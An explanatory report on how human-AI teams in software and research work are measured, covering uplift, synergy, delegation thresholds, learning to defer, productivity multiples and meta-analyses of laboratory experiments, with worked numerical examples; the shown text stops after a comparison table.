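# Human-AI teams and the growing set of technical tasks handed to AI models

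## What is being compared: the person, the model and the two together

In technical work, a human-AI team is a person who does a job with the help of an AI model, usually a large language model such as those behind OpenAI's ChatGPT or Anthropic's Claude. Researchers mainly ask whether the two together do better than the person alone or the model alone, and which tasks the person can hand over entirely, now that companies release a more capable model every few months. Most of the evidence comes from software engineering and AI research, where people hand over an unusually large share of their work and a computer can check at least part of the result by running it.

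Suppose an engineer at a company that sells train tickets has to fix a fault that sometimes puts the wrong date on confirmations for customers who book close to midnight. Working alone, she reproduces the fault, reads the code and discovers that one part of the program records London time while another records the customer's local time. She corrects this and writes a test that will catch the fault if it returns. The job takes her two hours.

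When she works with a model, she pastes the bug report and the relevant files into a chat window. The model proposes three possible causes. She knows the system well enough to dismiss two of them, asks for a fix for the third, rewrites part of it and runs the tests. She finishes in 80 minutes.

Or she hands the whole job to an agent, which is a model that works in steps with tools such as a code editor and a terminal. She gives it the bug report and turns to something else. Within 40 minutes the agent has produced a pull request, a proposed change to shared code that others review before merging. She spends 15 minutes reading the change and accepting it.

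**Uplift** is the gain in speed, quality or value that a person gets from having AI, measured against a stated baseline. The assisted fix took 80 minutes, compared with two hours of unaided work, so it was 50% faster and took a third less time. These two ways of quoting a gain are easy to confuse, but 50% less time would have meant working twice as fast. For the agent's fix, the uplift depends on whether one counts the engineer's time or the total time elapsed. She spent 15 minutes on it, an eighth of the unaided time, but 55 minutes passed between the report and the accepted fix, so customers got the correction only about twice as fast.

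Neither clock measures quality. The agent's change might repair the midnight bookings but break those made on the night the clocks go back. Value is even harder to infer from time, because people do more of a task when it becomes quicker. Once small fixes take 15 minutes, the engineer may start on minor faults she would have left alone for years. This is **task substitution**, a shift of working time towards tasks that AI has made quicker. As a result, an eightfold speed-up on the tasks she now does can be worth far less than eight times her old output.

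**Augmentation** means that the person with the model does better than the person alone. **Synergy** means that the person with the model does better than either does alone. In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) observed that many studies measure only augmentation, while most people who talk about the promise of human-AI teams have synergy in mind. They reasoned that if the team could not beat its better member, one would simply use that member.

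**Delegation** is handing a whole task to a model and judging only the result, or checking in occasionally. The engineer's third method is delegation, but her second is not, because she took part in the diagnosis and the writing. The **delegation boundary** is the line between tasks that are worth handing over at an acceptable risk and tasks that are not. It depends heavily on the model, the person and the way of checking. An engineer who knows the booking code can spot a bad fix in 15 minutes, while a newcomer might need the full two hours to be equally sure, and would then have saved nothing. If the same fault were in the code that charges customers' cards, and that code had no tests, even the experienced engineer might reasonably do the job herself. The boundary therefore depends only partly on the model's time horizon, which is researchers' term for the length of task it can finish alone.

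### Four comparisons inside one question

"Does AI help?" can mean at least four things: whether the team beats the person, whether it beats the model, whether it beats the better of the two, and whether a team with a new model beats a team with an old one. Some invented scores show how much the answers can differ. Suppose a company collects 100 old bug reports and counts how many each arrangement fixes correctly within a day.

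| Who does the work | Bugs fixed correctly, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Engineer alone | 60 |
| Older model alone | 50 |
| Engineer with older model | 70 |
| Newer model alone | 85 |
| Engineer with newer model | 80 |

With the older model, the team beats the engineer by 10 and the model by 20. There is synergy, because the team beats the engineer, who is the better of its two members. With the newer model, the team beats the engineer by 20 but falls 5 short of the model, which is now the better member. Augmentation has doubled, but there is no longer synergy. The **release-to-release gain**, the difference between a team using a newer model and the same kind of team using an older one, is 10.

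The team's margin over its better member equals the smaller of its margins over the person and the model. If T, P and M are the scores of the team, the person and the model, then T − max(P, M) = min(T − P, T − M). So a study that did not test the model alone cannot establish synergy, however large the benefit to the person. In their later survey of experiments (*AutoAnalysis*, 2026), Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone compute synergy only where an experiment also scored the AI alone, and treat the team's margin over the AI as a separate, secondary measure.

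The comparison that matters depends on the decision being made. For a hospital or bank that cannot let a model act without a person, the sensible baseline is the person alone. Vaccaro and colleagues make this point about settings where law, ethics or safety rules out full automation. A company deciding whether its engineer should still take part in every fix needs to compare the team with the model alone. A company that already pays for an older model and does not intend to return to unaided work mostly wants to know how much each release improves on the last.

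The model's score of 85 against the team's 80 is not enough to justify leaving the engineer out, because the scores measure only how many fixes were correct, not what happens in the other cases. An engineer who cannot find a fault will often leave the report open, so everyone knows that the bug is still there. A model may deliver a plausible change that passes the tests and fails in use. If one such change costs the company more than five unfixed bugs, the team is the better choice despite its lower score. However, the team also takes up the engineer's day, which counts in favor of using the model alone.

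A person and a model may together manage a task that neither can do alone. Vaccaro and colleagues left such cases out of their analysis because they required a score for each member working alone, but these might be the cases where teams gain most.

One practical advantage of the fourth comparison is that nobody has to give up AI. *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot of this kind, run that year by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates what AI models can do. Every participant worked on the same problem, speeding up a script that fine-tunes a model (trains an existing model further). Each had eight hours of active human time, and METR randomly assigned them to work with either Anthropic's Fable 5 or its older Opus 4.6. This design isolates what the newer model adds, but it doesn't measure how much either team gains over a person with no AI.

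### From code completion to agents

Engineers' options for working with AI have widened quickly. GitHub Copilot, released in 2021, completed the line or function a developer was typing, and the developer accepted or rejected each suggestion within seconds. After ChatGPT came out in November 2022, many developers described problems in a chat window and copied code back and forth. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June 2024, belongs largely to this stage. Claude 3.7 Sonnet followed on 24 February 2025, together with Claude Code, a tool that runs in a developer's terminal. Anthropic's *Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Code* presented the tool as a way to "delegate substantial engineering tasks" and said it could search a codebase, edit files, write and run tests, and submit the changes. The company reported that, in early testing, Claude Code completed in one pass some tasks that would take a person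 45 minutes or more.

Since then, runs have grown longer and involved more agents. Anthropic released Opus 4.6 on 5 February 2026, according to its *Release notes*, and added teams of agents that work in parallel on parts of one job. Fable 5 followed on 9 June. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced Fable 5.2 on 9 November and says it can work on loosely defined engineering problems for days. The product page, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, describes it coordinating hundreds of subordinate agents, sometimes more than a thousand. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, according to Rojas (2026) in *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models*, and OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* offers it for the user's "hardest projects". These sellers' descriptions are good evidence of what people are now meant to do with the tools, but weaker evidence of how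 well it goes.

### Why a result may not outlast a release

In 2021, a developer working "with AI" approved suggestions one line at a time. In late 2026, the same phrase can describe a developer who occasionally checks on a model during a day-long run. We can learn little about the second arrangement from a trial of the first, and even between consecutive model releases, a result can become outdated for several reasons.

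In the invented scores, synergy can turn into a loss when the model overtakes the person, even though every team has improved. Progress is also uneven across tasks. Anthropic said that Fable 5's lead over the company's other models grew with the length and complexity of the task, so an experiment built on half-hour exercises could find almost no difference between two models that differ greatly on a week's work. Findings of failure probably go out of date faster than findings of success. If an old model could fix the midnight bug, a newer one most likely can too, but the old model's failure at something harder is little evidence of how its successor would do.

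Research moves more slowly than model releases. Between 5 February and 1 September 2026, Anthropic listed eight new Claude models, counting each pair of Fable and Mythos (a version for approved users in fields such as cybersecurity) as one. The first survey by Vaccaro and colleagues appeared in 2024 and covered experiments published from January 2020 to June 2023, before Claude 3.5 Sonnet was released. To keep up, their 2026 survey uses AI agents to repeat the search and analysis as new studies come out, partly because findings about earlier systems may not carry over to newer ones.

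A model's name also doesn't reliably identify what people used. The programmer Willison explained in *Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Code* that Anthropic skipped the number 3.6 because users had already given it to the October 2024 update of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so two different models shared the older name. Access to Fable 5 stopped on 12 June 2026, three days after its launch, and returned on 1 July, so a survey of its users in the last week of June would have found them using something else. Even when it was available, its safeguards sent queries on some topics to the weaker Opus 4.8, so a security engineer and a web developer who both reported using Fable 5 may not have had the same help.

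People change too, and this can make the measurement less reliable. METR studied experienced open-source developers using the AI tools of February to June 2025, and that August it began a new experiment with a larger pool of developers and newer tools. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026), in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, reported that a growing number of developers declined to take part because they did not want to work without AI. This is a **selection effect**, a distortion that arises when the people or tasks measured differ systematically from those left out. The developers who declined are plausibly the ones who gain most from AI, so an estimate of AI's benefit based on the rest will tend to be too low. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which changed who volunteered. Some participants ran several agents at once, which made it hard to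 tell how much time they spent on any one task.

### Kinds of evidence

No single method covers all four comparisons, and some useful studies make none of them. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) tested public models for abilities that bear on AI research and development. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) gave six models real tasks from the research group Epoch AI and judged the results by the standard the group sets for its employees. Both studies examine what a model can deliver, which people need to know when deciding whether to delegate, but neither measures how much a person gains by working with a model.

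| Kind of evidence | Question it can answer | What it compares |
|---|---|---|
| Theory | When can a team beat both its members, and when does handing work over pay? | Any of the four, under stated assumptions |
| Laboratory experiments | How do people decide and create with a model's help, on tasks with a clear score? | Team with person; sometimes also with model |
| Randomised trials | How does access to AI change the speed or quality of technical work? | Team with person |
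| Comparisons of successive models | What does a newer model add for people who already use AI? | New team with old team |
| Tests of models working alone | How long and how hard a task can a model finish unaided? | Model with model, or with human working time |
| Graded real work | Would a professional accept what the model delivers? | Model with a professional standard |
| Surveys and work logs | What do people hand over, and what do they think they gain? | Team with the person's own guess at unaided work |
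| Studies of whole organisations | Does a firm or laboratory produce more as its staff take up AI? | The organisation before and after, or heavy users with light users |

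## Theory: when a team beats its members and when handing work over pays

A person and a model that judge the same cases can correct each other only where their answers differ. Suppose an engineer and a model each judge whether 100 proposed changes to the ticket company's code are safe to merge. The engineer gets 70 right, the model gets 80 right, and both are wrong on 10. Then only the engineer is wrong on 20, only the model is wrong on 10, and both are right on 60.

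So they disagree on 30 changes. If they keep every answer they agree on and settle a share s of the disagreements correctly, the team scores 60 + 30s. The team beats the engineer once s exceeds 1/3 and the model once it exceeds 2/3. *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) calculates the team's score the same way, by adding the cases both get right to the disagreements the team resolves correctly.

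An engineer who sides with the model every time settles 20 of the 30 correctly, or 2/3, and scores the model's 80. She improves on her own 70 without exercising any judgement, but to beat the model she has to know when to overrule it. *Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making* criticises many experiments in which people, like her, only had to follow a more accurate AI to do better than they would have done unaided.

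Now suppose a newer model gets 95 right and shares only 3 errors with the engineer. Both are right on 68 changes, and they disagree on 29, of which the model has 27 right. The team scores 68 + 29s, so it beats the model only if s is above 27/29, or about 93%. If the engineer settles 80% of disagreements correctly with either model, her team scores 84 with the older one and about 91 with the newer one. The team scores about 7 points higher with the newer model but trails it by almost 4, whereas it beat the older model by 4.

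Her judgement is no worse, but she has less to correct. Perfect judgement would add 10 points to the older model's score but only 2 to the newer one's, and she gains those 2 only if she leaves the model's other 27 answers unchanged.

How much the errors overlap also matters. The table keeps the engineer at 70 and the older model at 80 and varies only the number of changes that both get wrong.

| Both wrong | Disagreements | Share to settle correctly to beat the model | Best possible team score |
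|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | over 60% | 100 |
| 6 | 38 | over 63% | 94 |
| 10 | 30 | over 67% | 90 |
| 20 | 10 | impossible | 80 |

If the engineer and the model erred independently, we would expect them to share six errors. If they share 20, the engineer makes every error the model makes, so she can never correct it. Synergy therefore gets harder as the model improves, unless its errors stay different from the person's and the person can recognise them.

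The calculation assumes that the team always picks one of its two members' answers. But people and models also talk, and *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) points out that a team may settle on an answer that neither member first proposed. Two members may also hold different pieces of evidence that are each too weak to act on. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a disease that affects one person in a thousand. A doctor and an AI each detect 70% of cases and wrongly flag 1% of healthy patients. One flag alone means only a 6.5% chance of disease, so neither would start treatment. If their errors are independent, two flags mean an 83% chance, so together they rightly decide on treatment that each would have decided against alone.

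### How different the errors are, and who can tell

In *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2022) studied overlap using distorted photographs that people and image classifiers sorted into 16 categories. They combined the answers statistically and compared a person-and-classifier pair with two people or two classifiers, a harder test than synergy. The correlation between a person and a classifier was around 0.4, against about 0.7 between two people or two classifiers. Even so, the mixed pair did better only within a fairly narrow range where the person and the classifier were similarly accurate. Zero correlation would have widened that range but not removed its limits.

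Those classifiers were far simpler than today's language models, whose errors may overlap more with people's. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (Byun and Wilder, 2026) found that people's and language models' errors were positively correlated on forecasting and social science questions. Telling the model to look for factors that others may have missed reduced the correlation but did not reliably eliminate it.

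This matters most when people don't know how good the model is, which is common just after a release. Byun and Wilder imagine a forecaster who knows her own accuracy and can see how often the model agrees with her, but has few outcomes to check it against. If she knew the model's true accuracy, she could gain from any new information in its answers. Since she doesn't, she wants a rule that improves her forecasts at every level of model accuracy she thinks possible. Such a rule exists if her errors and the model's are uncorrelated or negatively correlated, and if she can assume that the model's answers have some minimum relation to the truth.

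With positively correlated errors, she can still be sure of a gain, but only if

shared error < minimum signal × noise share.

The shared error is the largest covariance the forecaster considers possible between her errors and the model's. The minimum signal is the smallest covariance she will assume between the model's answers and the truth, and the noise share is the fraction of the variance in her own forecasts that is noise. To guarantee her a gain over working alone, the shared error must be less than half the minimum signal if half the variance is noise, and less than a tenth of it if a tenth is noise. A gain is therefore harder to guarantee for a better forecaster, whose forecasts contain less noise. Synergy would require more than a gain over working alone.

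People may also use the model's answer badly. Amin and colleagues consider a person who treats the answer as independent evidence when she and the model have drawn on the same facts. For example, an engineer who has read a misleading comment in the code might feel reassured when a model that has read the same comment agrees with her. In one of their illustrations, the person already knows two-thirds of the model's information, and her own information is as precise as what everyone knew beforehand. By their formulas, the model makes her decisions worse until its precision reaches about 68% of hers. The team then beats both members until the model is about 10% more precise than she is, after which she should leave the decision to the model.

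In this setup, a user who weighed the evidence perfectly would always add something. The paper concludes that the model alone will eventually outperform the team if models keep improving and people's use of them does not. The second condition may not hold, since engineers who work with a model every day presumably learn some of its tendencies.

Settling disagreements by stated confidence does not guarantee that a team will outperform its members. *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* (Peng, Garg and Kleinberg, 2024) considers yes-or-no questions on which every member is calibrated, so that answers given with 90% confidence are right 90% of the time. It proves that any fixed rule for combining the members' probabilities will sometimes do worse than the least accurate member, unless the rule practically always follows the same member. Such rules include averaging the probabilities,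 taking a majority vote and following whoever is more confident.

To see why, suppose the engineer is 90% confident that each of 100 changes is safe, and 10 of them are not. Her calibration doesn't determine which 10 are unsafe, so they might be exactly the ones that a model calls unsafe with only 60% confidence. A team that follows the more confident member would then get all 10 wrong, even though both members are calibrated across all their cases.

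The theorem allows one exception, since a team can safely follow a member who is both calibrated and completely certain. So one workable arrangement is to let the model decide and have the person override only obvious errors. The proof concerns the worst case, and averaging may well work on typical problems. To find out, a team needs a record of who was right when the person and the model disagreed, which confidence scores alone cannot provide.

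### Learning to defer

Such records make it possible to train a system to choose who should answer. In the older approach, a model abstains when it is unsure. *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (2026) traces work on the trade-off between errors and abstentions back to Chow in 1970. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, objected that abstaining makes sense only if whoever takes over will do better. They proposed **learning to defer**, in which training accounts for the person's errors as well as the model's. The system either answers each case or passes it to the person, and its penalty depends on how wrong the final answer is, whoever gives it.

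Madras and colleagues imagine a model that often misses melanomas without pigment. If it deferred based only on its own uncertainty, it would pass these cases to the doctor. But if the doctor is even worse at spotting them, the patient is better off with the model's unsure judgment. For the same reason, a fairly confident model should sometimes pass a case to a doctor who specialises in it.

In the code-review example, suppose 60 of the 100 changes are routine and 40 touch old, poorly documented code. The older model gets 57 of the routine changes and 23 of the others right, while the engineer gets 42 and 28. Giving the routine changes to the model and the rest to the engineer yields 57 + 28 = 85 correct, which beats both the model's 80 and the engineer's 70. Whoever assigns the changes only needs to know beforehand which kinds each is better at, and doesn't have to compare answers or settle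 disagreements.

*Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (2020), by Mozannar and Sontag, describes a system in which one part answers and another decides whether the model or the person should answer. A model of limited size can then concentrate on cases where the person is weak. *Sample Efficient Learning of Predictors that Complement Humans* (2022), by Charusaie, Mozannar and colleagues, analyses the benefit of training a model for those cases rather than for the lowest average error. This approach suits a classifier that a hospital trains on its own staff's decisions, but it suits a general model much less well because millions of people with different weaknesses use it and a successor replaces it within months.

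A related argument is that the most accurate model may not be the best teammate. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2020), in *Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?*, consider a person who either accepts a model's answer or ignores it and solves the problem herself. A correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong one costs β points, and solving it herself costs λ points in effort. If she is right with probability a, she should accept whenever the model's confidence is at least

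a − λ / (1 + β).

Suppose the person is always right, a correct answer earns one point, an error loses one point, and solving a case herself deducts half a point. She should then accept a model's answer only if it is at least 75% likely to be right. Out of 100 cases, model A is certain and right on 50 and 70% reliable on the other 50, so it gets 85 right. Model B is certain and right on 60 and 50% reliable on the other 40, so it gets 80 right. With A, she accepts 50 answers and solves 50 cases for a net half point each, for a total of 75 points. With B, she accepts 60 and solves 40, for a total of 80. The less accurate model makes the better team because A's advantage is entirely in cases that she would solve herself anyway.

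Bansal and colleagues trained models directly for the team's payoff. In predicting deaths among hospital patients, a simple linear model trained this way lost 0.4 points of accuracy but raised the team's expected payoff from 0.69 to 0.76. However, that expected payoff was calculated from the model's own probabilities. When they counted actual right and wrong answers, the payoff fell from 0.80 to about 0.77, and it also fell on their other three real datasets. The argument still holds, but they had not found a dependable way to train such a model.

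Recent language models can also make the choice themselves, without special training. In *Who Takes the Lead?* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026), models shared a maze with a person. The three models that could solve the maze alone mostly called on the person when the person was closer to the exit. Four of the paper's authors played the human part, so the result is only an illustration, but it shows that a model that seldom asks for help may be dividing the work correctly.

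### When delegation pays

So far the person has looked at individual answers. With delegation, she hands over a whole task and needs to know whether the expected cost is lower than the cost of doing it herself. A simple rule captures most of what matters:

expected cost = specifying + checking + (1 − p) × [d × T + (1 − d) × L]

Here p is the chance that the model succeeds, and d is the chance that her check catches a failure. T is the time she needs to do the task herself, which she has to spend if she catches a failure. L is the loss from a failure she misses, in the same units as T. The model's running time does not appear because she can do something else meanwhile.

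The midnight booking bug would take the engineer 120 minutes to fix herself. If specifying the job and checking the result take 30 minutes together, and she catches every failure, delegation takes 30 + (1 − p) × 120 minutes on average, where p is the model's chance of success. That is less than 120 minutes whenever p exceeds 25%, so delegating can save time even if the model fails on most attempts.

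Now suppose she catches only 80% of failures, and each one she misses loses the company 1,200 minutes (20 hours) of work. Each failure then loses 0.8 × 120 + 0.2 × 1,200 = 336 minutes on average, and delegation saves time only if p exceeds about 73%. The table gives the success rate the model needs for other values, still with a two-hour task and 30 minutes of specifying and checking.

| Share of failures caught | Missed failure costs 20 hours | Missed failure costs 200 hours |
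|---|---|---|
| 100% | 25% | 25% |
| 95% | 48% | 87% |
| 80% | 73% | 96% |
| 50% | 86% | 99% |

Catching 95% of failures instead of 80% lowers the threshold for delegating by 25 percentage points when a missed failure loses 20 hours. Few model releases would affect this decision as much. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) likewise lists the severity of failure and the difficulty of checking among the features that matter for delegation, and gives mathematical proofs and formally verified code as examples of work that is easy to check automatically.

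The rule slightly understates the case for delegation because it leaves out the engineer's own mistakes. If 5% of her fixes fail unnoticed, and each failure loses the same 1,200 minutes, doing the job herself takes 180 minutes on average. The success rate the model needs for delegation to save time then drops from 73% to 61%.

If the model fails, she can also ask it to try again. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI's test on professional tasks, estimated the savings for an expert who reviews a model's work, asks for another attempt if it is unsatisfactory, and eventually does the job herself if the attempts keep failing. In the terms used here, this expert catches every failure. For her, another attempt is worthwhile whenever checking it takes less time than p × T. That holds only if the attempts are independent, and a model that misunderstood a task once may well misunderstand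 it again.

Checking takes time, so a sensible person does less of it as the model improves. Suppose an extra half hour of checking raises the engineer's catch rate from 80% to 95%, which reduces the average time lost per failure from 336 to 174 minutes. The extra half hour saves time overall only if the model succeeds less than about 81% of the time. Above that, failures are rare enough that the extra checking takes more time than it saves, so she should accept missing a larger share of them.

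*Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) extends this problem by letting the worker also choose how hard to check. In the basic model, the cost changes in proportion to the share of work delegated, so the best choice is to delegate either all work of a given kind or none of it. A small change in a worker's ability to check can therefore switch her from doing all of that work herself to delegating all of it.

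A better model can also leave an employer worse off. Suppose that a missed failure costs the company 1,200 minutes but costs the engineer only 120, because other people do most of the cleaning up. With d at 80%, she benefits from delegating once p exceeds 25%, but the company benefits only once p exceeds 73%. If a new release raises p from 20% to 50%, she starts to delegate, and the company's expected cost per task rises from 120 to 198 minutes. The company could make her bear more of the loss or reward her for checking. Huang and colleagues find that rewards for visible checking shrink the range in which delegation lowers quality.

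The catch rate in real work may be far below 80%. Huang and colleagues illustrated how to estimate it using 38 cases that one clinician had read both with and without an AI. They assumed that the clinician delegated every reading to the AI and then checked the result. The clinician took about a third less time with the AI, and the estimated catch rate was only 9%. This estimate is a poor guide to clinicians in general because it relies on one clinician and a strict definition of success, but it is a good reason to measure d rather than assume it.

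### What a new release changes

A new model release mainly raises p. If p rises from 60% to 80% in the example with a 20-hour loss, the expected time for delegating the bug falls from 164 minutes to 97, and the task crosses the delegation boundary. The specification may also be shorter if the new model needs less explanation.

Its effect on d could go either way. The new model might write better tests and flag uncertain results, which would make failures easier to catch. Or it might stop making crude errors and leave only subtle ones, which are harder to catch. Suppose p rises from 80% to 90% while d falls from 80% to 40%. Failures halve, but missed failures rise from 4% to 6% of all tasks, and the expected time rises from 97 to 107 minutes. A team that measures only the success rate would judge this release an improvement even though it takes them more time.

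The release does not change L, because charging customers' cards twice does the same damage whichever model wrote the code. With a 200-hour loss and an 80% catch rate, even a model that succeeds 95% of the time falls just short of making the handover worthwhile. The company can reduce L, for instance by trying a change on 1% of customers first and making it easy to undo. For many high-stakes tasks, that may make handing over the work worthwhile sooner than waiting for a better model would.

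Delegation can also expand in jumps, because tasks come in sequences. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) describes a data scientist who defines a question, fetches data, analyses it, drafts a report and presents it. She might hand the three middle steps to a model as one chain and check only the report. The chain needs one check instead of three, but it is less likely to succeed than any single step in it.

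Suppose a job has five steps, each check takes 20 minutes, and the model repeats failed work until it passes. If each step succeeds 60% of the time, checking every step takes 167 minutes on average, while a single check at the end takes 257, because the whole chain succeeds only 8% of the time. At 90% per step, checking every step takes 111 minutes and the single check takes 34. An improvement from 50% to 60% would not change which arrangement is faster, but above about 67% the single check takes less time, and it makes sense to drop the other four checks at once.

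Demirer and colleagues show that handing over a step the person does better can be worthwhile if it sits between two steps the model does well. In data on business processes and occupations, they found that the same kind of step was more likely to go to AI when AI also did the steps next to it. Their reasoning assumes that a report takes no more effort to check when the model has also done the analysis behind it. That seems optimistic for a step like fetching data, because a wrong choice might not show in a well-written report. If d falls as the chain grows, the best chain length is shorter than their theoretical model implies.

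### What a productivity multiple measures

The delegation rule covers one task that someone has already decided to do. Over a month, people also change which tasks they do, so "AI makes me twice as productive" can mean at least three things, which METR distinguished in a May 2026 note.

Uplift on old tasks is how many times faster a person could get through the work she did before AI. Uplift on new tasks is how many times longer her present work would take without AI. Uplift in value is how many times more her output is worth now than before. METR's result is that

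uplift on old tasks ≤ uplift in value ≤ uplift on new tasks.

The proof assumes little more than that people choose their tasks sensibly. Suppose AI would let the engineer finish her old week's work in three-quarters of the time. She could then do 1⅓ times as much of everything, for 1⅓ times the value. If she chooses a different mix, it must be worth at least as much to her, so the uplift in value is at least 1⅓. Now suppose her new week's work would take 1½ weeks without AI. Before AI, she could have done two-thirds of it in a week, and whatever she did must have been worth at least that much. So her new output is worth at most 1½ times the old.

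In METR's example, an engineer works eight hours a day writing documents and pull requests, each of which takes an hour. She writes four of each. AI then halves the time a pull request takes but doesn't change the time a document takes. She still spends four hours on each type of work, so she now produces four documents and eight pull requests.

- Her old tasks would now take 6 hours instead of 8, an uplift of 33%.
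- Her new tasks would have taken 12 hours instead of 8, an uplift of 50%.
- If value is the square root of documents times pull requests, it rises from 4 to about 5.7, an uplift of 41%.

The measures differ more when the speed-up is larger. In METR's second case, pull requests that took five hours now take one. With the same formula for value, the uplift is 67% on old tasks, 124% in value and 200% on new tasks. All three figures describe the same person using the same tool, so someone who wants a dramatic headline can truthfully report the largest.

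*Formal Uplift* (Cunningham and Whitfill, 2026) lists all the assumptions. The person has a fixed amount of time and spends it on the most valuable mix of tasks. AI does not make any task slower. Twice as much of everything is worth twice as much. The person also has accurate beliefs about how much AI speeds up each task, which is perhaps the least realistic assumption. METR adds that people also spend time learning tools that may pay off only later, and that there is no standard way to divide work into tasks. If such distortions are large enough, the order of the three measures could reverse.

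The gap between value and uplift on new tasks is widest for what METR calls **Cadillac tasks**, which people do only because AI has made them much quicker. Suppose the engineer would spend up to two hours on a small program to sort her photographs, but writing it herself would take 40. With an agent, she finishes it in one hour. She has worked 40 times faster and can say she saved 39 hours, but because the program was worth only two hours of her time, she is better off by the equivalent of one hour. Similarly, one of the two authors began building personal apps once Claude Opus 4.5 could produce a working one in a single attempt. They note that he had built almost none before, which is evidence that the apps were not worth much to him. They suggest that such tasks may partly explain why workers report feeling several times more productive while national statistics show only modest growth.

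A time saving can mislead even when the list of tasks predates AI. Tamkin and McCrory (2025) of Anthropic estimated that using the Claude chatbot raises productivity across the economy by roughly 17%. As METR recounts it, they found that people regularly used Claude for tasks making up about 11% of work, weighted by wages, and that it cut the time for those tasks by 80%, a fivefold speed-up. Under Hulten's theorem, a standard approximation from economics, the productivity gain is the share of work multiplied by the logarithm of the speed-up, and 0.11 × ln 5 is a little over 17%.

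METR thinks this estimate is probably too high, although the shares describe old work, which would suggest a lower bound. The tasks came from O\*NET, a US government database whose entries are broad, such as preparing reports and memos. Suppose someone spends ten hours a week on memos, and only one of those hours goes on routine summaries that Claude can do five times faster. The chat records would show a fivefold speed-up on memos. Applying that speed-up to all ten hours gives a saving of eight hours, but the true saving is 48 minutes. People also bring Claude the work it is best at, and this selection effect raises the estimate too. The criticism seems right, but METR gives no corrected figure, which would require knowing how much of each entry Claude speeds up.

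### The cap set by work that AI does not speed up

When AI speeds up part of a job, the rest still takes as long as before. Suppose an engineer spends 40% of her time writing code and 60% on meetings, reviews and deciding what to build. If AI makes the coding five times faster, the same work takes 0.6 + 0.4/5 = 68% of the time, so she is 1.47 times as fast overall. Making the coding ten times faster raises that only to 1.56, and instant coding would raise it to 1.67. Computer scientists call this limit Amdahl's law. If a share f of the work stays at its old speed, the total speed-up cannot exceed 1/f.

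The time it takes to specify and check work also limits the gain from delegation. Even with a perfect model, an engineer who needs 30 minutes to specify and check a two-hour task can complete at most four times as many tasks by delegating them, unless she specifies faster or checks less.

The cap is looser when people can switch to the work that AI speeds up. In METR's first example, an engineer spends half her day on documents, which AI doesn't speed up, and half on pull requests. If pull requests became 100 times faster, her uplift on old tasks would be just under 2. But under METR's formula for value, her output would be worth ten times as much, because the many extra pull requests would partly make up for the lack of documents. If instead every pull request needs its own document, the extra ones are worthless, and even instant pull requests could only double her output. Demirer and colleagues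 assume this stricter case, in which every step must be complete before anything counts as output.

Much software work looks closer to the strict case, since a change doesn't help customers until a colleague reviews it and someone releases it. Faster coding can even slow those later steps if changes arrive more quickly than reviewers can read them.

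## Laboratory experiments on people and models deciding together

In a typical laboratory experiment, every question has a known answer, so researchers can score the person, the AI and the team on the same cases. Vaccaro and colleagues pooled the results of 106 such experiments from 74 papers in a 2024 meta-analysis. Many of the experiments tested several conditions or used several measures, so the analysis included 370 comparisons.

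On average, the teams did better than people working alone but worse than the better of the person and the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues combined measures as different as error rates and quality grades using Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation (a measure of how widely participants' scores vary), with a correction for small samples. The teams beat people alone by 0.64, which would lift an average participant above roughly three-quarters of those working unaided, but fell 0.23 short of the better of the two. On a test with a standard deviation of 10 points, those differences would be about 6.4 and 2.3 points.

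The result depended heavily on whether people or the AI scored higher alone. Teams beat both by an average of 0.46 when people outscored the AI. When the AI outscored people, teams beat people by 0.74 but scored 0.54 below the AI.

Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with experiments by Cabrera and co-authors, which used the same interface and participant pool for several tasks and an AI that was right 73% of the time on each. People spotting fake hotel reviews scored 55% alone and 69% with the AI, which would have done better by itself. People identifying birds scored 81% alone and 90% with the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI, and the scores fit this. If people's errors and the AI's were independent, people settled about 60% of their disagreements with the AI correctly on the reviews, but needed 69% to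 match the AI's score. On the birds they settled about 86% correctly and needed only 61% to match their own unaided score.

There may also be a simpler reason. People had the final say in more than 95% of the systems, and if they usually kept their own answers, that would do little harm when they were the better judges but a lot when the model was.

The type of task also mattered. About 85% of the comparisons involved decisions, in which people chose from a fixed set of options, and the teams trailed their better member by 0.27. In creation tasks, such as writing a text or making an image, the teams outperformed their better member by 0.19. This lead could be due to chance, since it comes from only 34 comparisons, but the difference between decision and creation tasks was statistically significant. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that creation tasks include routine parts that an AI can fill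 in while the person supplies the idea, whereas in most decision experiments the person and the AI both made the whole decision. By this classification, writing a fix with a model is a creation task, and judging whether a finished fix is safe to merge is a decision task.

### Results with generative AI

Most of these experiments used older AI that could not write or hold a conversation. In October 2026, Vaccaro and colleagues repeated the analysis for generative AI only. They covered 420 papers, almost none of which were in the first analysis, and found much the same pattern.

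| Comparison (Hedges' g) | Papers from January 2020 to June 2023 | Generative AI, as of October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Team against person alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
| Team against the better of person and AI | −0.23 | −0.35 |

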